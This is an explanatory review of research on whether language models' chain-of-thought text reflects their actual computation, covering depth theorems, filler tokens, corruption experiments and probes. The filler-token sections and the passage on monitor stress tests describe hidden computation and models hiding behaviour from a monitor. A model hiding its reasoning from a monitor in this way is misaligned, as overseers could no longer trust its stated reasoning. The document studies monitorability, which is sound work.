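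The imitation error is the average distance between the distribution of imitated texts and the distribution of texts the model would write itself. It ranges from 0, when the two are identical, to 1, when they have no text in common. If a model scores 90% on a task with a ceiling of 20%, any shallow imitation of its reasoning must have an error of at least 0.7. The reasoning must therefore contain steps that build on one another, and the number of these steps must grow with the length of the input.

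Both theorems assume a transformer with a fixed number of layers, a context length at most polynomial in n, and numbers stored with about log n bits. They also assume that a shallow process produces the replacement, since otherwise the replacement could contain a solution computed elsewhere. The theorems apply regardless of how the model was trained.

The proof uses the fact that a fixed number of shallow circuits, joined end to end, is still a shallow circuit. A model may use thousands of forward passes to write its reasoning, but if a researcher replaces that text, nothing from those passes reaches the answer. Only the process that produced the replacement and the pass that produces the answer still contribute, and together they cannot exceed the accuracy ceiling. For the Depth theorem, He and colleagues use the imitation as the replacement. Accuracy then falls by no more than the imitation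 error, but it must fall to the ceiling or below.

Neither theorem relies on an unproved conjecture, but showing that a particular task has a low ceiling does. He et al. use the 60 even permutations of five objects, which are those that an even number of swaps can produce. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as conjectured, then no shallow circuit does appreciably better on long random lists of these permutations than guessing, which is right one time in 60.

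The argument for this works by disguise. Suppose a shallow circuit did slightly better than guessing on random lists. Given any list, one can insert a random permutation and its inverse between each pair of neighbouring moves, and one more random permutation at each end, then merge each move with the permutations beside it. The new list looks completely random, but its answer reveals the answer to the original. Disguising the list many times and comparing the circuit's answers would solve every list exactly, still at a fixed depth, which contradicts the conjecture. (The result for all sufficiently long lists needs a slightly stronger version of the conjecture.)

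With all 120 permutations of five objects, a shallow circuit can do better than chance. It can count the odd moves to work out whether the result is even or odd, then guess among the 60 permutations that match. Its accuracy is therefore at most 1/60, twice the rate of blind guessing.

A third theorem, Locality, is that a shallow circuit can predict the answer from the question and the finished reasoning at least as accurately as the model does, since the model needs only one more forward pass to produce the answer. Locality is weaker than sufficiency because the circuit may read the question as well as the reasoning.

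### Tests of the ceiling

He and colleagues trained small transformers to write out running products of the 60 permutations. The models answered correctly at every length, up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the text with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%, compared with a chance rate of 1.67%. Models also trained with reinforcement learning scored 71–80% with their own reasoning and 1.4–1.9% without it.

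These numbers match the prediction but are weaker evidence for the theory than they seem, because the same models also fell to chance on addition modulo 60, where the ceiling is 100%. The models had learned to answer from a chain of thought and failed without one even when a shallow solution existed.

Models trained to answer without any reasoning text test the depth limit more directly. He and colleagues trained them to predict the running product at every position, then measured how far into the list each model stayed correct:

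| Layers | Moves tracked correctly, approximately |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 30 |
| 8 | 110 |

For the 2-layer and 4-layer models, the distance levelled off with longer lists, as a depth limit predicts. On addition modulo 60, models without reasoning text kept their full accuracy at 128 numbers.

In another experiment, models failed to learn a computation that, in theory, they had enough layers to perform. Their accuracy stayed at chance when they wrote down only every second running product, or fewer. A 4-layer model can combine about 30 moves in one pass, so a lack of depth cannot explain the failure when the gaps between written products are small.

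The researchers then described the permutations in words, as rotations of an object, to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. With its full reasoning, the largest model solved 62% of four-rotation problems and 29% of eight-rotation problems. With filler or no reasoning, no model exceeded 3% at any length. But the models did equally badly without their reasoning on versions with a ceiling of 100%, and a shallow circuit can easily handle four rotations. The results show how much the models depended on writing out their reasoning, but not that they failed without it because of limited depth.

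No one knows the maximum share of mathematics benchmark problems that a model could solve without its reasoning text. Replacing the reasoning with filler lowered the accuracy of four open-weight models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 82 points on the 2024 edition of AIME, a harder competition, and by 69 points on the 2025 edition. Between 13% and 33% of the MATH-500 answers were still correct without the reasoning, and the largest model had the highest share. The models could have bypassed their reasoning on those questions, whether or not they normally do.

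Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the text, even though the correct answer still appeared in 33–45% of the shuffled texts. He et al. attribute this to the limits of a single pass, which would have to put the tokens back in order. A simpler explanation is that the models had never learned to read scrambled text.

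### Filler tokens: computation that the words do not show

The words in a chain of thought carry information from one pass to the next, and their positions give the network more room to compute. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, separate these two effects. Filler that is the same for every question carries no information about the problem, so any work on the question that the extra positions make possible is part of the direct path.

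Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that a commercial model did no better with dots before its answer than when it answered at once. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that the transformer architecture allows a benefit. They trained a small 4-layer transformer to say whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero when each digit position is summed separately modulo 10. For example, 13, 45 and 52 do, because 1 + 4 + 5 and 3 + 5 + 2 both equal 10. The model reached 100% accuracy with dots, but without them it failed on longer lists, even after five times as many training steps.

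The dots can help because the work splits into independent parts. At each dot, the network can add one pair of items. The next layer can check whether some third item completes the sum, and the answer position can then check whether any dot succeeded. This takes only a few layers, however long the list. Filler allows more parallel computation but no more sequential steps, and a model with a polynomial number of filler tokens remains inside TC⁰. Dots would not help it follow the five cups through an arbitrarily long list of moves.

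The models had difficulty learning to use the dots. They needed training examples with the pairwise sums written out in a fixed order, so that each sum could be computed separately. Examples in which later steps depended on earlier results, as in ordinary reasoning, did not teach them to use the dots.

Some recent large models benefit from filler without such training. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on multiplying four-digit numbers, evaluating nested arithmetic expressions and counting the variables in a piece of code. They put a fixed sequence, such as a list of animals or the digits of pi, between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose by as much as 13 percentage points, though there was no gain for some models and tasks. Filler also let Claude Opus 4.5 satisfy a hidden arithmetic constraint without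 losing accuracy on its main task.

A gain from filler does not prove that the model used the filler to work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues used an attention mask to stop the filler positions from reading anything before them, including the question, and the filler still helped on multiplication without worked examples. Those positions cannot have computed anything specific to the question, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model spread its attention. Other masking experiments did not reveal one mechanism that held across tasks and types of filler. The effect also varied with the number of worked examples, since on multiplication the filler sequences that hurt Qwen3-235B most with no examples helped it most with five or ten.

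Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, have stronger evidence of hidden computation, from tasks with clear intermediate results. The simplest asks for a fact plus a number, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. The table gives accuracy without filler and with it:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | 54% → 72% | |
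| Sum of two facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Last letter of a fact, such as a capital city | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler placed before the question did not help. The causal mask prevents that filler from attending to the question, so the result fits the idea that filler positions do computation specific to the question. Attention patterns in layer 40 of DeepSeek V3 also fit this idea. The answer position normally places about 16% of its attention on the question. With filler after the question, this share fell to 3–4%, and 13–18% went to the filler positions, which themselves attended to the question.

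The researchers then looked for the intermediate results with the logit lens, a method that converts a hidden state into the tokens it most resembles. When the task was to add two facts, the first fact appeared at the early filler positions, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both facts still appeared but the sum did not.

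To test whether the model used this information, they copied the stored attention data at the filler positions from one question's run into another's. In the one-fact task, the answer matching the copied fact rose from a typical rank of 96th among the model's candidate tokens to 11th, and it became the model's answer in 13% of cases. The dots were the same in both runs, so the difference must have come from the hidden states.

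An auditor may still be able to detect hidden computation of this kind. Brauer and colleagues passed the decoded tokens to another language model, which recovered the intermediate values in 82–94% of cases without being told what they were. But these tasks have short, well-defined intermediate values, and the method needs access to the hidden states of the model being audited.

They also compared filler with written reasoning on the system of equations. With filler, the intermediate values appeared in order from earlier layers to later ones, as they did when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. The depth argument predicts this difference, because only written reasoning lets the model feed a value it has computed back in at the bottom layer.

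Reasoning text can also serve as filler. Each token a model writes gives it another position in which to compute, whatever the text means. Better accuracy with a chain of thought therefore doesn't by itself show that the model used the steps it wrote.

### Where the bounds do not reach

The theorems don't require a model to use its reasoning when the ceiling is 100%, as it is for easy questions and for large problems that divide into parallel parts. Even a task that is hard in the worst case may have a high ceiling on the inputs that occur in practice. In an example by He and colleagues using the 60 permutations, nearly every list contains at most three moves that change anything. A shallow circuit that picks out those few moves is almost always right, although no shallow circuit solves every possible list if the conjecture holds.

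The results about circuit classes also hold only for sufficiently long inputs, and nobody has worked out how long that is for a commercial model. An 8-layer network followed about 110 permutations, and large models have many more layers. Opaque serial depth avoids this problem by giving a number for a real model, but nobody knows how to use a depth of 10,000 to determine the hardest question the model could answer without writing out its reasoning.

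A model that needs to write out its reasoning may still rely on it only in part. It might use the text for the steps that have to happen in order and take everything else from the question. The Necessity theorem also applies only to correct answers. Following a hint that names a wrong option takes very few steps, so a model that needs its reasoning to solve a problem can still answer directly from the hint.

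The theorems also don't require the text to make sense to a person. A model could record the positions of the cups as "3 1 2 5 4" or in a code of its own, and the proofs would be the same. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately count text as readable even if training has garbled it, so that developers can calculate a model's depth before training it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that models' words should mostly carry their usual meanings because models learn to write by imitating people. They add that this argument weakens as reinforcement learning gives models other reasons to choose their words. They also point to stress tests in which models that needed their chain of thought struggled to hide their behaviour from a monitor. However, they expect that training a model specifically to hide its behaviour would eventually work.

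## Experiments that cut or alter the reasoning text

Theoretical results show that there are questions a model can't answer without its reasoning text. For questions it could answer without the text, only an experiment can show whether it uses the text. The simplest kind of experiment changes the reasoning C and keeps the question Q the same, to test whether the original reasoning is necessary for the answer. Researchers can run it without access to hidden states, on any model that lets them replace its reasoning text.

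### Four ways to change the text

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* set the pattern for these experiments in 2023. Lanham and colleagues used a 175-billion-parameter model, trained to be a helpful assistant, and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 reasoning texts for each question, averaging four sentences, and then asked the model for its answer. They altered the texts in four ways:

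- Early answering: they cut the text after each sentence in turn and asked for the answer at once.
- Added mistakes: another model rewrote one sentence so that it contained an error, and the original model continued the reasoning from there.
- Paraphrase: a model that could not see the question reworded the beginning of the text, and the original model continued from there.
- Filler: they replaced the whole text with rows of dots.

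Early answering and added mistakes both test for post-hoc reasoning, which is text written after the model has internally settled on its answer. If the model has already settled, cutting or damaging the rest of the text should not change its answer. One question says that 30% of a population owns a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, then asks what share of the population has at least four. The model originally reasoned to the right answer, 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in that reasoning, the model went on to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

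To sum up such results, Lanham and colleagues plotted the share of answers that matched the original answer against the share of the text that came before the cut or the mistake. If the reasoning makes no difference, the curve runs along the top of the plot at 100%. The area over the curve (AOC) is the space between the curve and the top, as a fraction of the whole plot. In an invented example with four-sentence texts, suppose that 40% of answers match with no reasoning, then 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% after each further sentence. Joining these points with straight lines leaves 0.70 of the plot under the curve, so the AOC is 0.30. Texts vary in length, so the score for a task is a weighted sum,

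AOC = Σ wₙ × AOCₙ

where wₙ is the share of texts with n sentences. A higher score means that the answer depends more on the text.

| Task | AOC, early answering | AOC, added mistakes | Accuracy without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% → 43% |
| LogiQA (logic exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% → 43% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% → 71% |
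| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% → 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% → 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% → 84% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% → 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% → 96% |

The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on the three science sets and more than 60% of the time on AQuA. Reasoning can also change answers without improving them. LogiQA has the second-highest scores, although accuracy rose by only one point, and on HellaSwag the reasoning lowered accuracy.

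The added-mistake scores are higher on every task, but chance may explain part of the gap. The model samples a new continuation after the mistake, and two continuations can end in different answers even when neither contains an error.

Lanham and colleagues paraphrased the beginning of each reasoning text and found that accuracy hardly changed, which is evidence against the model encoding hidden information in its choice of words. They reworded only the beginning because the model almost always stated its answer near the end, so a paraphrase of the whole text would have included that answer.

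The filler dots brought no gain, but *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) found that counting from 1 to 300 before answering raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on easy competition problems from 45% to 51%. Claude Opus 3 was the earliest model with a measurable gain. GPT-4.1 did not improve, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on generated arithmetic problems fell from 53% to 32%.

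### Model size, and agreement that comes from guessing

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a measure that takes less compute, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion one. On addition problems, agreement rose with model size, and each model's agreement was higher on easier sums. We would expect this if models bypass their reasoning more when they can work out the answer directly. But models below 13 billion parameters often changed their answers less than the 13-billion model did, and they gained little or no accuracy from reasoning.

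Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three families of open models. They found similar trends and a flaw in the measure. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, gave the same answer with and without reasoning on every ARC Easy question they tried, but only 23% of its answers were right. It picked the same letter almost every time. On TruthfulQA, where the right option is always A in the original ordering, this model scored 100% without reasoning.

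To correct for this habit, they shuffled the answer options and asked again, without reasoning. Let U be the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and N the share on which it picks the same letter before and after the shuffle. The corrected score is

U / N

A model that always picks A has U = 1 and N = 1, so its score, U/N, is 1. A model that knows most of the answers to four-option questions changes its letter when the right option moves, so its N is close to 1/4. If its U is 0.92, it scores about 3.7. A score of 1 is therefore low on this scale, and the smallest models no longer look unfaithful. Among the Llama 2 models, agreement still rose with size after the correction.

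The corrected score tracked accuracy closely (R² = 0.74, against 0.025 for the uncorrected one), so Bentham and colleagues doubt that it measures faithfulness. Part of the link is arithmetic. The largest Llama 2 model got 92.4% of ARC Easy questions right without reasoning and 91.8% with it. Two right answers to the same question always agree, so the model's answers with and without reasoning must match on at least 84% of questions, however it used its reasoning text. N also tends to fall as accuracy rises, which pushes the score up further.

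Agreement also shows only that the model could have answered from the question, not that it did so when the text was there.

### Following the answer as the reasoning grows

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked how the answer changes over the long texts that reasoning models write. After each sentence, they closed the reasoning, supplied the opening words of an answer and recorded how the model completed it. This gives a series A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer with no reasoning and Aₙ the answer with all of it. A switch occurs wherever two neighbouring answers differ.

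The answers flickered. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B moved to another option and back within three sentences about twice per text. The researchers therefore also produced smoothed figures, which count a new answer only once it has lasted for several sentences. These are the smoothed figures for Qwen3-4B:

| Task | Questions with no switch | Average switches | Tokens after the last switch (share of reasoning) |
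|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 67% | 0.61 | 867 (43%) |
| Maths with a numerical answer | 24% | 1.64 | 1,193 (52%) |
| Writing a search query | 63% | 0.41 | 107 (45%) |
| Choosing a software tool | 99% | 0.02 | 856 (57%) |

Averaged over all the tasks, the model changed its answer on only 32% of questions and wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. It almost never changed its choice of tool, but it changed its answer on three-quarters of the maths problems. The token counts must leave out questions where the answer never changed, since the entire text would count on those. The token count for tool choice is therefore based on about a dozen questions out of 1,000.

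Accuracy differed in the same way. When the researchers cut off Qwen3-4B's reasoning almost immediately, saving 99% of the tokens, its accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on multiple choice and about 60 on maths. Without that reasoning, the model could seldom work out a number, though it could often still choose the right option.

An answer can also be stable because the model never found a better one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, 49% of texts had no change of answer after smoothing, but only 5% of the answers were right.

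Datta and colleagues describe the text after the last switch as largely redundant. That is reasonable for saving computation, but it is weaker evidence that the model had already decided. The method records only the leading answer, whose probability could rise from 30% to 99% without a switch. The later text may also contain checks that would have changed the answer if they had revealed an error. Probes that decode answers from hidden states measure more directly when the model settles on an answer.

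### The last line of the text

A reasoning text usually ends by stating its answer, so damaging the end may remove a piece of reasoning or only a number that the model was about to copy. Garcia (2026) separated these two effects in *The Last Word Often Wins*.

He gave models worked solutions to GSM8K word problems in place of their own reasoning. Each solution ended with a line such as "The answer is 41". He then corrupted the first, middle or last third of the solution by swapping plus for minus, raising numbers by one and making similar changes. Finally, he repeated the test after removing only the answer line. These are the results for Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters:

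| Solution given to the model | Accuracy with answer line | Accuracy without answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 97% | 96% |
| First third corrupted | 98% | 94% |
| Middle third corrupted | 97% | 90% |
| Last third corrupted | 21% | 92% |

Corrupting the last third of the solution lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points with the answer line in place, but by only 4 points without it. Without the line, the middle of the solution was also slightly more important than the end. A researcher who tested only solutions with the answer line would naturally overestimate the importance of the final steps.

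A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar reversal on competition mathematics. Corrupting the last third of a solution lowered the model's accuracy from 69% to 6% when the solution ended with a boxed answer, but only from 54% to 51% when it did not. Garcia also wrote problems whose solutions define the important quantities at the start and never restate the answer. On these, corrupting the first third lowered the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third lowered it only to 70%.

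Removing the answer line can disturb a model in other ways. In one version, Garcia replaced it with a sentence about verifying the computation, and Qwen 2.5-7B then gave 94 of 100 answers with the wrong sign. With a more neutral sentence, its accuracy on intact solutions was still only 27%, compared with 61% with the answer line. Garcia therefore separately analyzed the 76 questions that the model got right in both formats. On these, corrupting the last third of the solution lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points with the line and 11 without it.

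### Correct steps, wrong answer

In a more direct test, Garcia kept every step correct and changed only the answer stated on the last line. Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 97% to 28%, and it gave the wrong answer from that line in 63% of cases. The model was able to use the steps, since on a related set of problems it got 58% right with the answer line removed, compared with 6% from the question alone. It also followed a wrong last line 69% of the time when the steps were its own, so the effect did not depend on reading someone else's work.

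Larger models resisted better. Garcia ran one version of the test on 100 questions with each of these models:

| Model | Correct despite the wrong line | Gave the wrong stated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 41% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 2% | 98% |
| Phi-4, 14B | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 94% | 1% |

The 32-billion-parameter model could answer 30% of these questions with no reasoning text, so it might have ignored the wrong line because it didn't need the text to answer. Garcia checked the other 70 questions separately, and the model still got 93% of them right, so it was drawing on the written steps.

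The decline with model size is less certain than the table suggests. In another version of the test, with a more emphatic wrong line, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the line 30% of the time, or every time if answers with the wrong sign count as matches. Qwen3-14B followed it 48% of the time. Garcia tested the 32-billion-parameter model only on the milder version and tested no larger models.

Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, does not appear to make models follow the wrong line. Qwen 2.5-7B followed it in 90% of cases without that training and in 59% with it. Lanham and colleagues had suggested that models without such training might depend more on the text in their context.

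Garcia concludes that small models mostly read off the stated answer. But the steps also had an effect, as he found by corrupting the steps and the last line independently. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted steps | 95% | 2% |

The steps hardly affected accuracy when the last line was right. But when the last line was wrong, correct steps raised accuracy from 2% to 40%, so even this small model did not simply copy that line.

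The location of the stated answer also affects how often the model follows it. When Garcia moved the wrong answer to a heading above the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time. A wrong number had its full effect only at the end of the text, just before the model answered.

### Answers while the text is being written

A model that copies the last line of a finished text may still have needed the earlier steps to produce that line. To test this, Garcia let Qwen 2.5-3B write its own reasoning on 200 GSM8K problems and interrupted it after each step. The model got 1.5% of the problems right with no reasoning, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% with the full text. Garcia divides accuracy after one step by accuracy with the full text and calls the result the early commitment ratio. It was 3.5% for this model and 4.1% for Qwen 2.5-7B.

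On these problems, fewer than 5% of the eventual correct answers were available after the first step. This need not contradict Datta and colleagues' finding that most answers never change, because the two studies count different things. A model choosing among four options can hit on its final choice by luck or by recognising it, but it has to work out a number. Datta and colleagues also found that answers usually changed on maths. Garcia's ratio also leaves out wrong answers, so a model that settled on a wrong number at the start and kept it would not add to the ratio.

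### Three checks on a corruption experiment

Garcia proposes three checks for anyone who damages reasoning text to find out which parts matter.

The question-only control comes first. The researcher removes all the reasoning and checks that accuracy falls by a statistically significant amount. If it doesn't, the model can answer from the question alone, and unchanged accuracy after the text is damaged is not evidence of how the text works. In Lanham and colleagues' tests, the model got 96% of ARC Easy questions right with or without the reasoning, so damaging the text could not show which steps were important. Those questions would still be a good place to look for bypass.

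Accuracy is a coarse measure for this control. LogiQA would probably fail it because reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet early answering showed that the reasoning often changed which option the model chose. Comparing the answers question by question would detect those changes. Greenblatt's results suggest also comparing the reasoning with filler of the same length, as well as with no text.

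Garcia's next check is to repeat the experiment with the text's statement of its answer removed. The answer may still appear elsewhere in the text. In the pens example, deleting "The answer is 41" leaves "36 + 5 = 41" in the line above.

The remaining check is to corrupt the beginning, middle and end of the reasoning text separately, because corrupting only the end does not show whether the model needed the final calculation or was copying the final number.

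Garcia applied these checks to a corruption test modelled on the 2023 one, and the apparent importance of the last steps disappeared. This does not overturn the earlier results as a whole, because he used different models and data, and because the model in the original added-mistakes test kept writing after the error and so produced a new final line. The early-answering test is more vulnerable to this problem. On AQuA, the model's answer seldom matched the original until the last two sentences, which could mean that the calculation finished there or that the text stated its answer there.

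### What the model did with the altered text

If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning text is cut or altered, it may have ignored the text, but it may also have repaired the error or found the same information elsewhere in the text. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports experiments that altered or deleted one step at a time. Even when the step was important, the model could recover the right answer from the other steps.

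*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaced single reasoning steps with steps of the same length from other problems. Replacing steps that had seemed unnecessary in a truncation test changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing a randomly chosen step lowered it by about 2 points. The exception was PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles in which each step depends closely on the others. There, replacing the seemingly unnecessary steps lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

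The question-only control can rule out complete bypass in such cases. Qwen 2.5-3B got 6% of GSM8K problems right from the question alone but 90% when given a solution with no answer line and a corrupted middle third. It must have used what remained of the solution, perhaps together with the question. To make recovery harder, the experiments in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupt one step and cut everything after it, so no later step can supply the missing information. The model can still use the question to correct the error.

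When the answer does change, the new answer helps to show why. Suppose the reasoning in the pens example is altered to say that the boxes hold 48 pens instead of 36, and the text stops there. An answer of 53 means that the model added the 5 loose pens to the 48, so it used the altered step. If the researcher instead leaves the steps alone and changes the last line to 43, an answer of 43 may just be copied. An answer of 17 in either case would suggest that the altered text had confused the model. Garcia recorded how often models gave the planted answer, which helps to separate copying from confusion. The AOC and the count of switches show only that the answer changed.

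## Measurements inside the model while it reasons

Altering the reasoning text shows whether the answer depends on it, but not when the model reached the answer or where in the network the answer came from. To learn that, researchers have to read or change the model's hidden states. Outside researchers can do this only with open-weight models, so the evidence comes mostly from models that are smaller or older than today's leading ones.

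### Decoding the answer while the model writes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact about a model from its hidden states. To build one, a researcher runs the model on many four-option questions and records the hidden states at some point in each run, along with the option the model finally chose. She then trains the classifier to predict that choice from the states. If the classifier also works on new questions, the states already contained information about the final answer at that point.

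Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes to find out whether reasoning models keep writing after they have an answer. They studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exams, which mainly tests recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

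They stopped each reasoning text at many points and predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

- **Attention probe:** a probe read the hidden states at every position so far and learned which positions to weight most heavily.
- **Forced answering:** the model itself had to answer at once, as in the early-answering tests.
- **Monitor:** another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text and named the option it seemed to be heading for, or replied "N/A" if the text showed no clear leaning.

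On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning, while the monitor became as accurate only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved gradually. The researchers quantified this by comparing how quickly each method's accuracy rose through the text. A difference near zero means the probe and the monitor gained accuracy at nearly the same rate.

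| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If the slopes cover the text from start to finish, 0.417 means the monitor gained about 42 percentage points more than the probe. The difference between easy and hard questions is large for DeepSeek-R1 and much smaller for GPT-OSS. The measure compares only slopes, so a probe that stayed ahead of the monitor by a constant amount would score zero.

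Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but the text doesn't reveal it. In one run on an MMLU question about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was over 90% before the reasoning began. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change.

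Later reasoning text can still affect the answer after the probe reaches high confidence. In another run, the model had to work out what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer.

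The gap between probe and monitor is therefore a better measure of what the text discloses than of what the model uses. The researchers told the monitor to reply "N/A" unless the text clearly leaned towards an option. A model that compares four options neutrally before choosing will produce a wide gap, even if the comparison could still have changed its choice.

A probe might also work out the answer itself instead of finding one that the model had reached. To check this, the researchers trained a probe on random labels, and it scored 28% on MMLU, against 88% for the real probe. This is a weak check, because nothing can predict random labels on new questions. Forced answering is better evidence, since it shows the same contrast without a probe. It also helps address the concern that the probes, which the researchers trained on MMLU and applied unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, may have missed answers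 the model had already reached on GPQA-Diamond.

Boppana and colleagues also looked at moments when the model seems to change course, marked by phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". In 215 of 522 MMLU runs, the probe for DeepSeek-R1 stayed at or above 90% confidence throughout. These runs contained 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. This suggests that the remarks partly reflect real uncertainty, though they still appear almost half as often in the high-confidence runs as in the other runs. They found that neither the change of course in the text nor the shift in the probe's confidence consistently came first.

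### Model size and stopping early

On MMLU, the final answer was easier to decode at the start of reasoning in larger models. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with four smaller models trained on its outputs. Averaged over the whole text, the best probe predicted the final answer with 55% accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 73% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 88% for DeepSeek-R1. For the smallest model, probe accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the text. Small models may have to work through questions that large models answer from memory.

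However, these models differed in more than size. The smaller ones had learned to reason by imitation. The probes also failed at many layers of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, possibly because their training was unstable.

The probe's confidence matched its accuracy well enough that it could be used to decide when to stop the model. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97%. (The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond.) So even on the hard questions, where the reasoning looked genuine, the model wrote a lot of text after its answer had become fairly predictable.

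### Answers that are there before the reasoning

The causal mask prevents the question's positions from attending to later tokens, so if an answer can be decoded at those positions, the model must have computed or guessed it from the question alone.

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, looked for such answers in Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model. They decoded its hidden states with the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens first adjusts each state for the average effect, over many texts, that a change at its layer has on the output. They had the model reason step by step through 100 questions of each of four types and kept the questions it answered correctly. They counted an answer as readable if a lens ranked it first at any layer and any position before the reasoning. For comparison, they applied the same test to a plausible wrong answer.

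| Type of question | Correct answers | Readable, logit lens | Readable, Jacobian lens | Wrong answer readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (one fact) | 80 | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
| Multi-hop (two linked facts) | 44 | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Serial (deduction, tracking changes) | 73 | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Ordering (arranging objects from clues) | 61 | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

In one question, the model had to name the capital of the country where the Sydney Opera House stands. At the question mark, before the model had written "Australia", the Jacobian lens ranked "Canberra" first from layer 25 of 34. For the ordering puzzles, the right answer was no more readable than a wrong one, so the model seems to have found it while writing.

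*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found a similar contrast using probes. The paper tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four yes-or-no tasks, and the probes read the hidden state at the last token before the reasoning. It measured their accuracy by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random run ending in "yes" than to one ending in "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

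| Task | AUC, range over five models | Average change in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | +1.2 points |
| Judging sports statements | 0.808–0.961 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | +9.7 points |

Cox and colleagues conclude that the early answer is less decodable where reasoning is more useful, but their results fit this only roughly. Reasoning helped about as much on sports as on logic, yet the early answers on sports were easier to decode. Of the five models, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on logic (24 points) and also had the most decodable early answers there, so a model can lean toward an answer early and still benefit from its reasoning.

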